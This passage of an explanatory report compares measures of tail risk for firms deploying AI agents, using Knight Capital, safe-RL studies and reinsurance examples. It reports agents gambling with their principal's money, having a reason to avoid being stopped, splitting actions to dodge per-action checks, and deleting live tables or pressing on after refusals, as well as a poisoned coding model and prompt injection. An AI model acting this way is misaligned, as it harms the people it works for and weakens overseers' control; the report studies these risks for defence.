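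In this example, the firm could soon tell from its records which kind of losses it had. At 100 incidents a year, the heavy-tailed fleet would have a loss of more than ten times the average nearly every year, and the exponential fleet would have one about once in 220 years. The firm still could not use its records to foresee a failure as rare as the loss of all customer data.

### Losses that arrive together

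The standard model assumes that losses arrive one at a time, so it leaves out common-cause failures. In *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, Klinge and Schmeck (2026) studied a similar problem for insurers whose claims arrive in clusters, as they do after a hailstorm. They replaced calendar time with a random clock that runs at normal speed on average but sometimes jumps ahead, so that all the losses from the skipped period strike at once.

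Klinge and Schmeck showed that clustering always raises the probability of ruin, even though the expected total loss stays the same. If very long jumps of the clock are common enough, the combined losses become heavy-tailed even though each individual loss is not. The probability of ruin can then fall arbitrarily slowly as the reserve grows.

Moderate clustering is enough to change the answer. Suppose incidents in the fleet with exponential losses come in batches of ten, with one-tenth as many batches as there were incidents before. The average bill is still $1m a year, but R falls from 0.17 to 0.03, and the chance of ruin with a $1m reserve rises from 5 in 100 million to nearly 4%.

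Unlike a firm minimising expected harm, a firm limiting its probability of ruin has to estimate how much agent failures cluster, and would pay to reduce that clustering, for example by updating agents in stages or running some of them on a different model. The result is only as good as the estimate, and a firm that wrongly assumes that failures are independent could underestimate its probability of ruin by a factor of nearly a million.

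### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of automation nearly ruining a firm is that of Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its software sent orders to exchanges without a person approving each one. The software was not an AI agent, but it could commit the firm's money faster than anyone could react.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician installing new code in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched that function on. The function was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not tested the function since.

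On the morning of August 1, 2012, the server received 212 customer orders and kept sending trades for them. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5bn in shares bought and $3.15bn in shares sold short. Knight lost more than $460m. (The company first reported about $440m, the figure that Srivastava and Sah also use in their case study.)

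Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. The account that collected the stray positions had a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volumes were high.

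A month before the loss, Knight Capital Group had $1.5bn of equity and $365m in cash, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2012). The loss was less than a third of that equity. Even so, Knight's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data* reported "substantial doubt" about whether the firm could stay in business, because customers were sending fewer orders and trading partners had lost confidence. Within days, a group of investors put in $400m in return for about 73% of the firm, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*.

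The u in the model should therefore be the largest loss a firm can absorb while others still want to do business with it. For Knight, that limit was well below its equity. A software company whose agents destroyed its customers' data might have an even lower limit, since its customers could leave before it had paid out anything.

Knight's earlier losses were also a poor guide to how much it could lose. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5m when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but, the SEC found, did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. The next failure had a different cause and cost about 60 times as much. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12m penalty, one of its officials said that brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

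Knight is weaker evidence for targeting the probability of ruin rather than expected harm, because the missing safeguards were cheap. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. If that check had cost $10,000 a year, expected loss alone would have justified it as long as it removed at least a 1 in 46,000 annual chance of losing $460m. The two targets would have led to different decisions only if the safeguard had been expensive, or if Knight had put the probability at practically zero, which it may have done.

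### Writing the limit into an agent

So far the firm has controlled its agents from outside. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward while restricting dangerous behaviour, try to make the agent itself respect the limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the usual method. The designer marks certain states as failures, such as a crashed spacecraft or a bankrupt portfolio, and assigns a cost of 1 to entering one and 0 to everything else. If a run ends at its first failure, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. The agent then maximises its reward subject to

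Pr(eventual failure) ≤ δ

where δ is the chosen tolerance. Training often replaces the limit with a penalty for failure. The algorithm raises the penalty while the agent fails too often and lowers it when there is room to spare. The limit thus ends up as a price, but one that follows from the tolerance and needs no estimate of the damage.

A firm that accepts a limit also implicitly puts a dollar value on avoiding ruin. In the earlier example, isolated backups left the firm $250,000 a year worse off on average than a second check on refunds, but cut the annual chance of ruin by about one percentage point. A firm that chooses the backups must value its survival at $25m or more, on top of the $100m of damage already counted in the average. Anyone who thinks that figure is far too high for a particular firm has a reason to loosen the limit.

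Many of these methods discount later costs, which can undermine the limit because the total is then only a discounted probability of failure. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a failure at step 500 counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. An agent could therefore satisfy the constraint by postponing disaster. Most of the field doesn't limit the probability of failure anyway. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the standard constraint is on expected cost, which is again an average.

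### Agents with their own survival at stake

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) showed that giving an agent a budget it must not exhaust can make it less careful. In the paper's model, gains add to the agent's budget, losses reduce it, and the agent stops for good when the budget reaches zero. The agent's only instruction is to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps.

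This rule creates two incentives. Stopping means losing all future rewards, so the agent has a reason to be cautious. But the agent never bears more than its remaining budget, so it also has a reason to gamble when a large loss would cost it no more than a small one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved conditions under which each incentive wins:

- With a large enough budget, the agent simply picks the action with the best average, and the budget needed for this shrinks as the end approaches.
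- With a small budget and many steps left, it tends to pick whatever keeps it running, even at a lower average reward.
- With a small budget and few steps left, it picks the action with the best upside and disregards how bad the downside is.

In one example, an assistant gains or loses a user's goodwill. A moderate answer earns 10 points with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extreme answer earns 10 with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With one step left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10 with either answer. Its own averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so it chooses the extreme answer. If that answer fails, the person it works for bears the other 90 points of the loss.

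A larger penalty for the bad outcome would not help, because the agent already ignores everything beyond its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the designer has to make a safer action more rewarding instead, and that this is guaranteed to work only if some available action shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one.

They also tried a game on five language models. The player starts with $1 and chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Running out of money ends the game. With three rounds, taking gold first gives an expected final balance of $6.88 if the player never has to pay a debt, compared with $6.50 for silver. The three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The reasoning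 models also chose silver in the three-round game when the researchers told them to answer quickly.

The owner of the money might see the short game differently. If the owner had to pay the debt, silver in every round would bring a sure gain of $3, while gold followed by silver would bring an average gain of $1. Nothing in the prompt indicated that anyone would forgive the debt. The reasoning models either assumed that someone would or did not consider it.

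Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this a demonstration, not a measurement. They report single answers from models that are now old, and Claude chose gold without working out the expected values. The proofs are stronger, though they assume a perfectly rational agent that knows all the odds. They are enough to show that a firm cannot protect itself by making an agent care about its own budget. An agent near its spending limit and the end of its task may most need an outside check. An agent with a long future may be too cautious to be useful, and it has a reason to avoid being stopped.

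### Losses beyond the reserve

A firm that looks only at its probability of ruin makes the same mistake as the agent with a small budget, because it ignores how far a loss exceeds the reserve. With $25m in reserve, it would treat a 1% chance of losing $30m and a 1% chance of losing $300m as equally bad, and would see no value in a safeguard that reduced the larger loss to the smaller one. But customers and creditors would bear $5m of the smaller loss and $275m of the larger.

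Minimising the probability of ruin can even lead a firm to choose the more harmful option. Suppose it must choose between a 1% chance of losing $30m and a 0.5% chance of losing $1bn, and either loss would ruin it. It would choose the second, although the expected loss is $5m a year instead of $300,000. The firm could avoid this mistake by setting a limit on the probability of ruin and choosing the option with the lowest expected loss within that limit, but only if the limit were 1% or more and the firm counted the whole loss, including the part that others bear. With a limit of 0.7%, it would have to choose the $1bn risk.

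The opposite problem arises just below the threshold. A $26m loss counts as ruin but a $24m loss does not, even though a firm left with $1m is hardly safe. Knight's experience suggests that lenders and customers lose confidence gradually over a wide range of losses, so small differences in the estimated reserve should not decide which safeguard a firm buys.

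## The case for limiting the average of the worst outcomes

Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst years, avoids both problems. It counts every dollar of a very large loss, and it treats a $26m loss as only slightly worse than a $24m loss. In the earlier choice between a 1% chance of losing $30m and a 0.5% chance of losing $1bn, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is $30m for the first and $500m for the second, so a firm limiting ES would choose the first.

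Customers, creditors and regulators have the most to gain from this target because they bear the part of a loss that a failed firm cannot pay.

### Measuring the tail

Let L be the firm's total loss in a year and α the worst fraction of years that it cares about, such as 1%. The formal definitions of value at risk (VaR) and ES are:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ α

ES_α(L) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with the integral running from 0 to α

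ES is thus the average of the VaRs at the chosen level and every stricter one. Banks and insurers usually call a 1% VaR the 99% VaR, and they name ES the same way.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives both the integral and a simpler definition of ES, the average of all losses at or above the VaR. The two can differ when many outcomes tie. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a system that causes no harm in 90 runs out of 100 and harm of 100 in each of the other ten. The integral gives 100, the average of the worst 10% of runs. The simpler definition gives 10, the average of all the runs, because the 90% VaR is zero and every run's harm is at or above zero.

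Refund errors cost the firm about $1m a year, and about once a century it loses customer records, which costs $100m. Safeguard X halves the refund errors, and safeguard Y caps the damage from losing the records at $10m.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard X | Safeguard Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $1.1m | $0.6m | $1.1m |
| 99.5% VaR | $101m | $100.5m | $11m |
| 97.5% ES | $41m | $40.5m | $5m |
| 99% ES | $101m | $100.5m | $11m |

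The 99% VaR leaves out the loss of records because that loss occurs in 0.995% of years, just under the 1% cutoff. The VaR is therefore only the cost of a bad year for refunds, and a firm that targeted it would buy X and see no value in Y. If the loss of records occurred once in 99 years instead of once in 100, the 99% VaR would jump from $1.1m to $101m, while the 99% ES would hardly change. Nobody could estimate the rate precisely enough to tell those two cases apart.

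Y cuts the 99% ES by $90m and X cuts it by $0.5m, but Y leaves the firm $250,000 a year worse off on average than X. One way to weigh these differences is to suppose the firm holds capital equal to its ES. Y would then free $89.5m more capital than X, which makes Y the better choice if holding capital costs more than about 0.3% a year. Nearly every firm's cost of capital is far higher than that.

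### Coherence and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, and called a measure that meets them coherent:

- **Monotonicity:** if one plan loses at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain loss of $1m raises the risk by $1m.
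- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two activities together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

ES meets all four. VaR fails the last one, so it can rise when a firm spreads its risks. Suppose a firm can run all its agents on one model, which has a 0.8% chance a year of a fault that costs $20m. Or it could split them between two models with independent faults, each with a 0.8% chance a year of a fault that costs $10m. The expected loss is $160,000 either way. With one model, the chance of any loss is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is zero. With two, the chance of at least one fault is about 1.6%, so the 99% VaR is $10m. A firm minimising VaR would therefore put everything on one model. The 99% ES is $16m for one model and about $10.1m for two, so a firm minimising ES would split them.

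Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that makes ES much easier to minimise. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use it in a form for rewards. For losses, it is:

ES_α(L) = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(L − η, 0)] }

Suppose the firm sets aside η dollars and pays a charge of 1/α dollars for each dollar of expected loss beyond η. With α at 1%, setting aside one more dollar adds $1 to the total and cuts the charge by $100 times the probability that the loss exceeds η. The total is lowest when that probability is 1%, where η equals the VaR, and this lowest total is the ES. In the two-failure example, η is $1.1m and the expected excess is just under $1m, so the total is about $101m. A firm can therefore minimise ES directly from a list of simulated losses, without working out the VaR first.

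The formula also ties ES closely to expected loss, because it gives every dollar of loss beyond the VaR the same weight of 100, whatever the size of the disaster. Losing $100m once in 200 years and losing $1bn once in 2,000 years each have an expected loss of $500,000 a year, and each adds about $50m to the 99% ES. Limiting ES shifts spending from preventing frequent errors to preventing rare disasters, but the firm still ranks rare disasters by their expected loss.

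Expected shortfall (ES) also gives no special weight to the firm's survival. A 1% chance of losing $20m has a 99% ES of $20m, while a 0.2% chance of losing $90m has a 99% ES of $18m. A firm with $25m in reserve that chose the risk with the lower ES would take the second, although only that one could ruin it. Someone who thinks a firm's survival matters beyond the dollars lost would need a separate limit on the probability of ruin.

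### What regulators use

Financial regulators have not settled on one measure. The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers use a 99.5% VaR over one year, while the Swiss Solvency Test uses a 99% ES over the same period. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, moved its market-risk rules from a 99% VaR to a 97.5% ES after the 2007–09 financial crisis, because VaR had failed to capture extreme losses.

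If losses follow a normal distribution, the two Basel measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. In the two-failure example, they are $1.1m and $41m. The change therefore matters most for rare, very large losses, which are the kind that worry people about agents.

These rules show that large institutions can calculate ES and hold capital against it. They are weaker evidence about what a software company should do, because banks and insurers have long loss records and supervisors who check their models, and the public has a special interest in keeping them solvent.

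### Can a firm check its estimate?

Critics of ES object that it is hard to test against actual losses. To test a 99% daily VaR, a bank counts the days when it lost more than the VaR, and expects two or three a year. To test ES, it must also measure how much more it lost on those days. Gneiting proved in 2011 that no scoring rule can reliably identify the best forecaster of ES, although such rules exist for VaR. But Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that a rule exists for forecasts of VaR and ES together. The Basel rules avoid the problem by using ES to set capital and VaR to test the bank's model.

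For agents, whether a firm can test a risk forecast depends more on the period it covers than on whether it uses value at risk (VaR) or the average of the worst outcomes. A firm should expect its losses to exceed a 99% yearly VaR once in a century, so it cannot test a yearly forecast of either measure. It can test a forecast for single jobs. With 10,000 jobs a month, the worst 1% contains 100 jobs, which is enough to average. Neither measure provides the missing information about disasters that have not happened yet.

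ES is also more sensitive than VaR to extreme data. With 1,000 recorded losses, the 99% ES is the average of the ten largest, so a single $10m loss adds $1m to it and barely moves the VaR. This sensitivity is partly a merit, because VaR is stable only because it ignores the size of the loss that the firm most needs to know about. But it makes ES hard to estimate when the tail is heavy. If the chance of a loss above x falls as x to the power −a, the ES far out in the tail is a/(a − 1) times the VaR, which is twice the VaR if a is 2, six times if a is 1.2, and eleven times if a is 1.1. A firm would need a great many large losses to tell 1.1 from 1.2. If a is 1 or less, the ES is infinite.

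Extrapolating from milder failures can mislead too. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested a method that scores how close a model comes to failing on each test input, then extends the trend in the highest scores to the far larger number of inputs the model will receive in use. They used real prompts marked as toxic and scored the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models. They attribute such errors partly to test sets that lack the rare kinds of input that cause the worst failures.

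They fix this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. Training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simple maze with rare traps. The error fell much less on the toxic prompts, typically by a factor of about three for the one small model they describe in detail.

Researchers can deliberately make an AI model's failures more common, which they can't do with hailstorms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model, sample harmful answers from it, and then correct for how much more often it gives them. The method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The method helps estimate the probability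 of a bad output for a given request, but the firm still has to estimate which requests will arrive and what the damage would cost.

### Decisions that contradict each other over time

An agent works in steps, and a firm that reapplies ES at each step can reverse its own decisions. Suppose a firm wants to convert a database and calculates ES over the worst 10% of outcomes. It can pay a contractor $110,000 or use an agent. The agent would start by inspecting the data, which is equally likely to be tidy or messy. If the data is tidy, the agent converts it for free, but with a 1% chance of destroying records worth $1m. If the data is messy, the agent needs $100,000 of paid help.

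Before the inspection, the agent's worst 10% of outcomes consists of a 0.5% chance of losing $1m and a 9.5% chance of paying $100,000. The average is $145,000, so the firm hires the contractor for $110,000. After the inspection, the ES of using the agent is $100,000 if the data is tidy (1% of $1m, divided by 10%) and $100,000 if it is messy. Both are less than the contractor's price, so the firm prefers the agent whatever the inspection finds, and it knew beforehand that it would.

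The reversal happens because the worst 10% of all outcomes include 1% of the tidy cases and 19% of the messy ones, rather than the worst 10% of each.

A firm can avoid this by making one plan at the start and keeping to it, but that is difficult when an agent's work is unpredictable. It can also work backwards, calculating the risk at the last step and then treating that figure as the loss at the step before. A measure built this way is time-consistent, meaning that if one option will look at least as safe as another in every later situation, it looks at least as safe now. However, the result no longer has a simple meaning. If a $1m loss happens only when two steps both go wrong, and each has a 10% chance of doing so, the ordinary 90% ES is $100,000, but the backwards calculation gives $1m.

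### Putting a toll on each action

The most developed proposal for applying a tail measure to agents as they work is the one by Chen, who works backwards in this way. The charge that Chen's software puts on a risky action, or toll, is the difference in risk between that action and its less committing safe default:

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if the agent takes the safe default)

Here ρ is the chosen measure of risk. For example, the toll for paying an invoice is the extra risk of paying it rather than taking the safe default of drafting the payment for someone to approve. The contract fixes the safe default in advance, because an operator who could choose it after seeing the toll would pick the one that made the toll smallest. If an action reduces risk, its toll is zero rather than negative, so the operator gets no credit for it.

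The exact toll is too slow to compute for every action, so the software checks a cautious upper estimate against the remaining budget and deducts that estimate instead. If there is at least a 95% chance that none of the estimates is too low, there is also at least a 95% chance that the agent's true tolls add up to no more than the starting budget. Chen calls this only an accounting guarantee, since it does not prove that tolls will reduce the agent's overall losses.

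An agent might try to avoid a large toll by splitting one action into many small ones. To prevent this, the software tracks the total exposure E within a boundary, such as one customer's refunds over a set period, and sets each action's toll to the amount by which the action raises a function Φ(E). The tolls then add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, however the agent divides the work.

In Chen's tests of this idea, a $500 refund required a reserve of 675, but ten $50 coupons required none because each was within the limit for small payments. Chen then calculated the reserve from the combined amount, E, using Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0), which gives 675 in both cases. An agent with a budget of 500 could still have issued seven coupons before running out, so Chen also made the software calculate the reserve for the whole bundle before allowing any part of it. These changes don't stop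 an agent from splitting an action across boundaries, for example by working through a second company, unless the contract links the two companies.

Chen also proves that an irreversible action has a positive toll if two conditions hold. First, in at least one plausible model of the world, the action never turns out better than the safe default and sometimes turns out worse, by more than any later step could repair. Second, the risk measure is sensitive to that difference. But permitting such an action raises the total capital the firm needs only if the action is riskier than everything the agent may already do. If an agent may already delete a whole database, the firm needs no more capital to let it delete one table, although each deletion still has its own toll.

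*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses a shrinking budget, but without the backwards calculation. Its software samples possible results of the next step, averages the worst of them with more weight on the very worst, and checks whether that average fits the remaining budget. With Llama3-70B, it cut the success rate from 45.5% to 14% for attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads, with no loss of performance when nobody was attacking. The losses are scores from rules and an AI rater, not dollars, so the budget cannot be compared with a firm's reserve.

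### When the toll has no finite value

Chen's main measure of risk is not ES. It is the entropic risk measure, which suits a step-by-step system because working backwards gives the same answer as measuring the total loss at once:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)]

The number γ sets how strongly the firm dislikes large losses. The measure is not coherent, because doubling every loss can more than double the risk. It also depends heavily on γ, which nobody can observe. For a 1% chance of losing $100m, the measure gives $1.7m if γ is 1 per $100m, $54m if γ is 1 per $10m, and $95m if γ is 1 per $1m.

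Heavy tails cause a more serious problem. Entropic risk depends on E[exp(γL)], the kind of average that Lundberg's bound on the probability of ruin also requires, and for a heavy-tailed loss this average is infinite for every positive γ. In the earlier example, the fleet's incidents cost $10,000 on average, and the largest losses become a hundred times rarer for each tenfold increase in size. A single incident has a 99% VaR of $90,000 and a 99% ES of $190,000, but its entropic risk is infinite. If the safe default leaves the firm exposed to the same kind of loss, the toll is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

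Chen's results do not cover this case. The proof that tolls are bounded applies only to bounded losses, and the result on irreversible actions assumes finite risks. The software would estimate the toll from a limited number of simulations, which always give a finite estimate, so it would not report an error. The estimate would be far too low until a simulation happened to include a huge loss.

A firm could restore a finite toll by limiting how much any action can lose. But if γ is large, that limit largely determines the toll. With γ at 1 per $1m, making the $100m loss a hundred times rarer reduces its entropic risk only from $95m to $91m. The firm would be doing an elaborate calculation to get an answer close to the largest possible loss. ES is better for heavy tails because it is finite whenever the average loss is, although a firm that uses it step by step has to accept the awkward backwards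 calculation.

### Testing the tolls

Chen's experiments measured how much reserve the software needed before it let agents do their work. They covered a simulated refund desk, recorded customer-service jobs for a retailer and an airline, and a database that agents had to clean up. The table gives the reserve at which the software released a given share of the agents' proposed risky actions. In some environments, more consequential actions count for more in that share.

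| Environment | Half released | Three-quarters released | 90% released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retailer | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The database needed 22 times as much reserve as the refund desk to release half of the actions. Chen says the database needed more because its worst actions are harder to undo. The refund desk has a limit on payments, while a deleted table is gone unless there is a backup.

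The best evidence for tolls comes from the refund desk simulation. A fixed limit on each action released 75% of the agents' authority, with an average loss of $287. Tolls with a budget of 700 released 77%, with an average loss of $147. However, the simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen invented the loss figures.

In the database, the budget mostly determined whether agents could make irreversible deletions. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs. With a budget of 6,250, no agent deleted anything irreversibly, and the average loss was $227. With a budget of 6,500, agents did so in 53% of runs, and the average loss was $947, compared with roughly $1,075 with no controls. A firm could have achieved much the same result by deciding whether to grant permission to delete.

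Chen also ran three models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) live on a real database, five times each on two tasks. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs, as expected, because the harmful actions exceeded the budget. After the first refusal, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further risky actions on average. With a budget of 6,500, the GPT models each deleted an in-use table in all five runs, while DeepSeek did so in two. A firm's loss at a given budget therefore also depends on the model, but five runs are too few to rank the models.

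The guarantee in these experiments is closer to VaR than to ES. The software sets a reserve for each action so that the chance of any action in a job losing more than its reserve is at most 5%. The guarantee does not limit how large the loss can be when it exceeds the reserve.

### Training models on their worst outcomes

Developers can also train a model to avoid the worst outcomes, instead of checking each action. A standard method called Safe RLHF trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a comparison between the new model's harm scores and the original model's. This comparison can put all the weight on the worst scores, as ES does.

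They tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters. The share of safe answers was 55% before safety training, 93% with Safe RLHF and 97% with the ES version, which therefore gave about half as many unsafe answers as Safe RLHF. A VaR version reached only 88%, with large differences between runs. The ES version had a slightly higher average harm score than Safe RLHF, but its worst outcomes were much less harmful, which is the trade-off the method is designed to make. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, although versions that put some weight on all outcomes matched Safe RLHF in helpfulness and gave about 96% safe answers.

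Chittepu and colleagues scored harm with the same model they had used in training, which favours the trained models. On a separate set of adversarial prompts with a different AI judge, the ES version won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Focusing on the worst outcomes can lower average performance, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues trained small models on different fractions of the models' own worst answers. In writing positive film reviews, a model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.66 on its worst 20% of answers, against 0.29 for a model trained on the worst 90%. On the worst 80%, which is close to a plain average, it scored 0.79 against 0.89. These scores varied a lot between runs. In a test of harmful answers, the model trained on the worst 10% did better on both measures.

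The study closest to agents' actual work is by Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*. They built 1,295 office tasks in which every request is harmless, but about 12% of the time a hidden hazard makes immediate action likely to cause irreversible damage. The agent can check first, for a small penalty. They compared ordinary training on average reward (GRPO), the same training with a limit on the rate of harm, and their own method, which uses an entropic measure to put most of the weight on the worst attempts. The table gives the share of hazardous cases that ended in harm, with the share of safe cases completed in brackets.

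| Model | Before training | Average reward | Average reward with harm limit | Tail-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92% (97%) | 99.7% (99.7%) | 99% (99%) | 67% (99%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85% (88%) | 99% (99%) | 97% (98%) | 82% (94%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 79% (96%) | 99% (99.5%) | 97% (96%) | 57% (95%) |

Training on average reward made every model more dangerous, because skipping the check usually earned more reward. A limit on the rate of harm barely helped. Tail-aware training made every model safer than it was before training, and lowered task completion by at most five percentage points compared with average-reward training. On another set of tasks, it eliminated harm by Qwen3-8B, which learned to ask permission nearly every time. Caution reduced OLMo-3-7B's completion rate more on those tasks, to 75% of the safe cases, compared with 85% under average-reward training.

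A defender of targeting expected harm would reply that the penalty for damage was too small. Dong and colleagues tried penalties eight times larger, and at least 94% of hazardous cases still ended in harm. They explain that GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase. Without the rescaling, a large enough penalty could have made checking the better choice on average. The result is therefore strong evidence against this way of training on averages, but much weaker evidence against minimising expected harm when the average counts the damage in full. Even the best model in the table caused harm in more than half of the hazardous cases, so a firm could not rely on training alone.

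A tail limit can also fail when a task has no reliable way to be both safe and useful. Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated robots with a harm budget of 25 per run. In three navigation tasks full of obstacles, standard methods that limit average harm left the worst 10% of runs at 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Some robots also exceeded the budget on average. One group stayed within it, averaging 19, but its worst runs averaged 139.

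Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter limit, most of them aimed at the tail, in 38 training runs. As the limits tightened, the robots almost stopped doing the task, yet the worst 10% stayed above about 130 in the fully evaluated runs. In simulated running, where a robot only had to stay below a speed limit, tail limits worked well, as did stricter limits on average harm in the few runs that tested them. By analogy, if an agent has no dependable way to do a job safely, changing the job or the agent's permissions should help a firm more than a better measure of the tail.

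## The case for capping losses without estimating probabilities

Expected loss, the probability of ruin and expected shortfall (ES) all depend on how likely each loss is. In the two-failure example, the firm assumed it would lose its customers' records once in 100 years, but it had no data to support that figure. Supporters of exposure caps argue that any probability for an event with no past data is invented. They conclude that the firm should limit how much it can lose, which it can work out from its permissions and contracts.

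A clean record gives little information about how often a rare failure occurs. If a failure has not occurred in n independent trials, the firm can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. After ten clean years at 1 million actions a year, that limit is about 3 failures in 10 million actions, or 0.3 a year. At $100m per failure, the expected loss could be between zero and $30m a year. Isolated backups cost $950,000 a year and prevent 90% of the damage, so they could reduce the expected loss by almost nothing or by as much as $27m a year, but they cap the damage from each failure at $10m whatever the failure rate is.

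### Risk and uncertainty

The argument rests on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight made famous in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). In his terms, people face risk when they know how outcomes are distributed across many similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. They face uncertainty when the situation is too unusual to be grouped with similar cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory.

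A business can treat a risk as an ordinary cost when the losses are predictable. In an example from *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, a nearly constant share of a champagne producer's bottles burst, so the producer adds the loss to the price. A firm whose AI agents issue about 1,000 mistaken refunds a year can treat them the same way. But if its agents have never destroyed its records, the firm has no past rate to use for that loss. It is more like the book's manufacturer, who must decide whether to expand his factory without enough similar cases to calculate the odds.

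Frank Knight's book only partly supports caps. He thought that statistics and guesses differ in degree, because no event is wholly unlike every other. He also accepted that someone betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, knowing only that the urn contains red and black balls, has to act as if the colours were equally likely. But he thought the stakes should matter as well as the odds, especially when a person's whole fortune or life depends on one decision. This supports treating ruin differently from other losses, but not ignoring probabilities.

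Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, challenged the idea that a guess can substitute for a known probability. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people whom Ellsberg asked preferred to bet on the first urn, whichever colour won. No single estimate of the second urn's contents fits both choices, because preferring the first urn for red implies that the second has fewer than 50 red balls, and preferring it for black implies fewer than 50 black balls, yet the second urn holds 100. Several leading decision theorists stood by these choices after thinking them through.

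Ellsberg concluded that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. His rule gives a weight of ρ to the best estimate and 1 − ρ to the worst plausible one. For the lost records, these estimates are $1m and $30m a year. If ρ is 0.9, the firm acts as if the expected loss were 0.9 × $1m + 0.1 × $30m = $3.9m. It would turn down the backups only if ρ were above about 0.998. Applying this rule still requires a range of probabilities, while setting an exposure cap requires only the largest possible loss.

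### Gen Re's calculation

In August 2026 Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), applied the idea to AI and cyber losses. Its imaginary insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each paying out at most $2m. The average premium is $15,000, for a total of $150m a year. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. These claims total about $50m a year, which the insurer can predict from its own records.

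Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons the model behind it so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, so Gen Re argues that nobody can estimate its probability. The insurer can still calculate the most it would have to pay:

4,000 policies × $2m = $8bn

This is 53 times the yearly premium. To reduce it, the insurer can write a sub-limit into each policy, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss. With a sub-limit of $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the most it would pay is:

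4,000 policies × $100,000 = $400m

That is about 267% of the yearly premium, and ordinary claims bring the total to 300%. Gen Re chose the sub-limit with this total in mind, because many reinsurance contracts stop paying at around 300% of premium. The calculation uses only counts, limits and premiums, so the result does not depend on the probability of the attack.

### Turning the calculation into limits on agents

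A firm can do the same for its agents. Suppose 50 agents issue refunds, no refund can exceed $1,000, and the payment system accepts up to 60 an hour from each agent. The system runs for eight hours a day, and staff check the accounts before it restarts. The table shows the most that one fault could cost in a day as the firm adds three limits, one at a time.

| Limit added | Calculation | Largest loss |
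|---|---|---|
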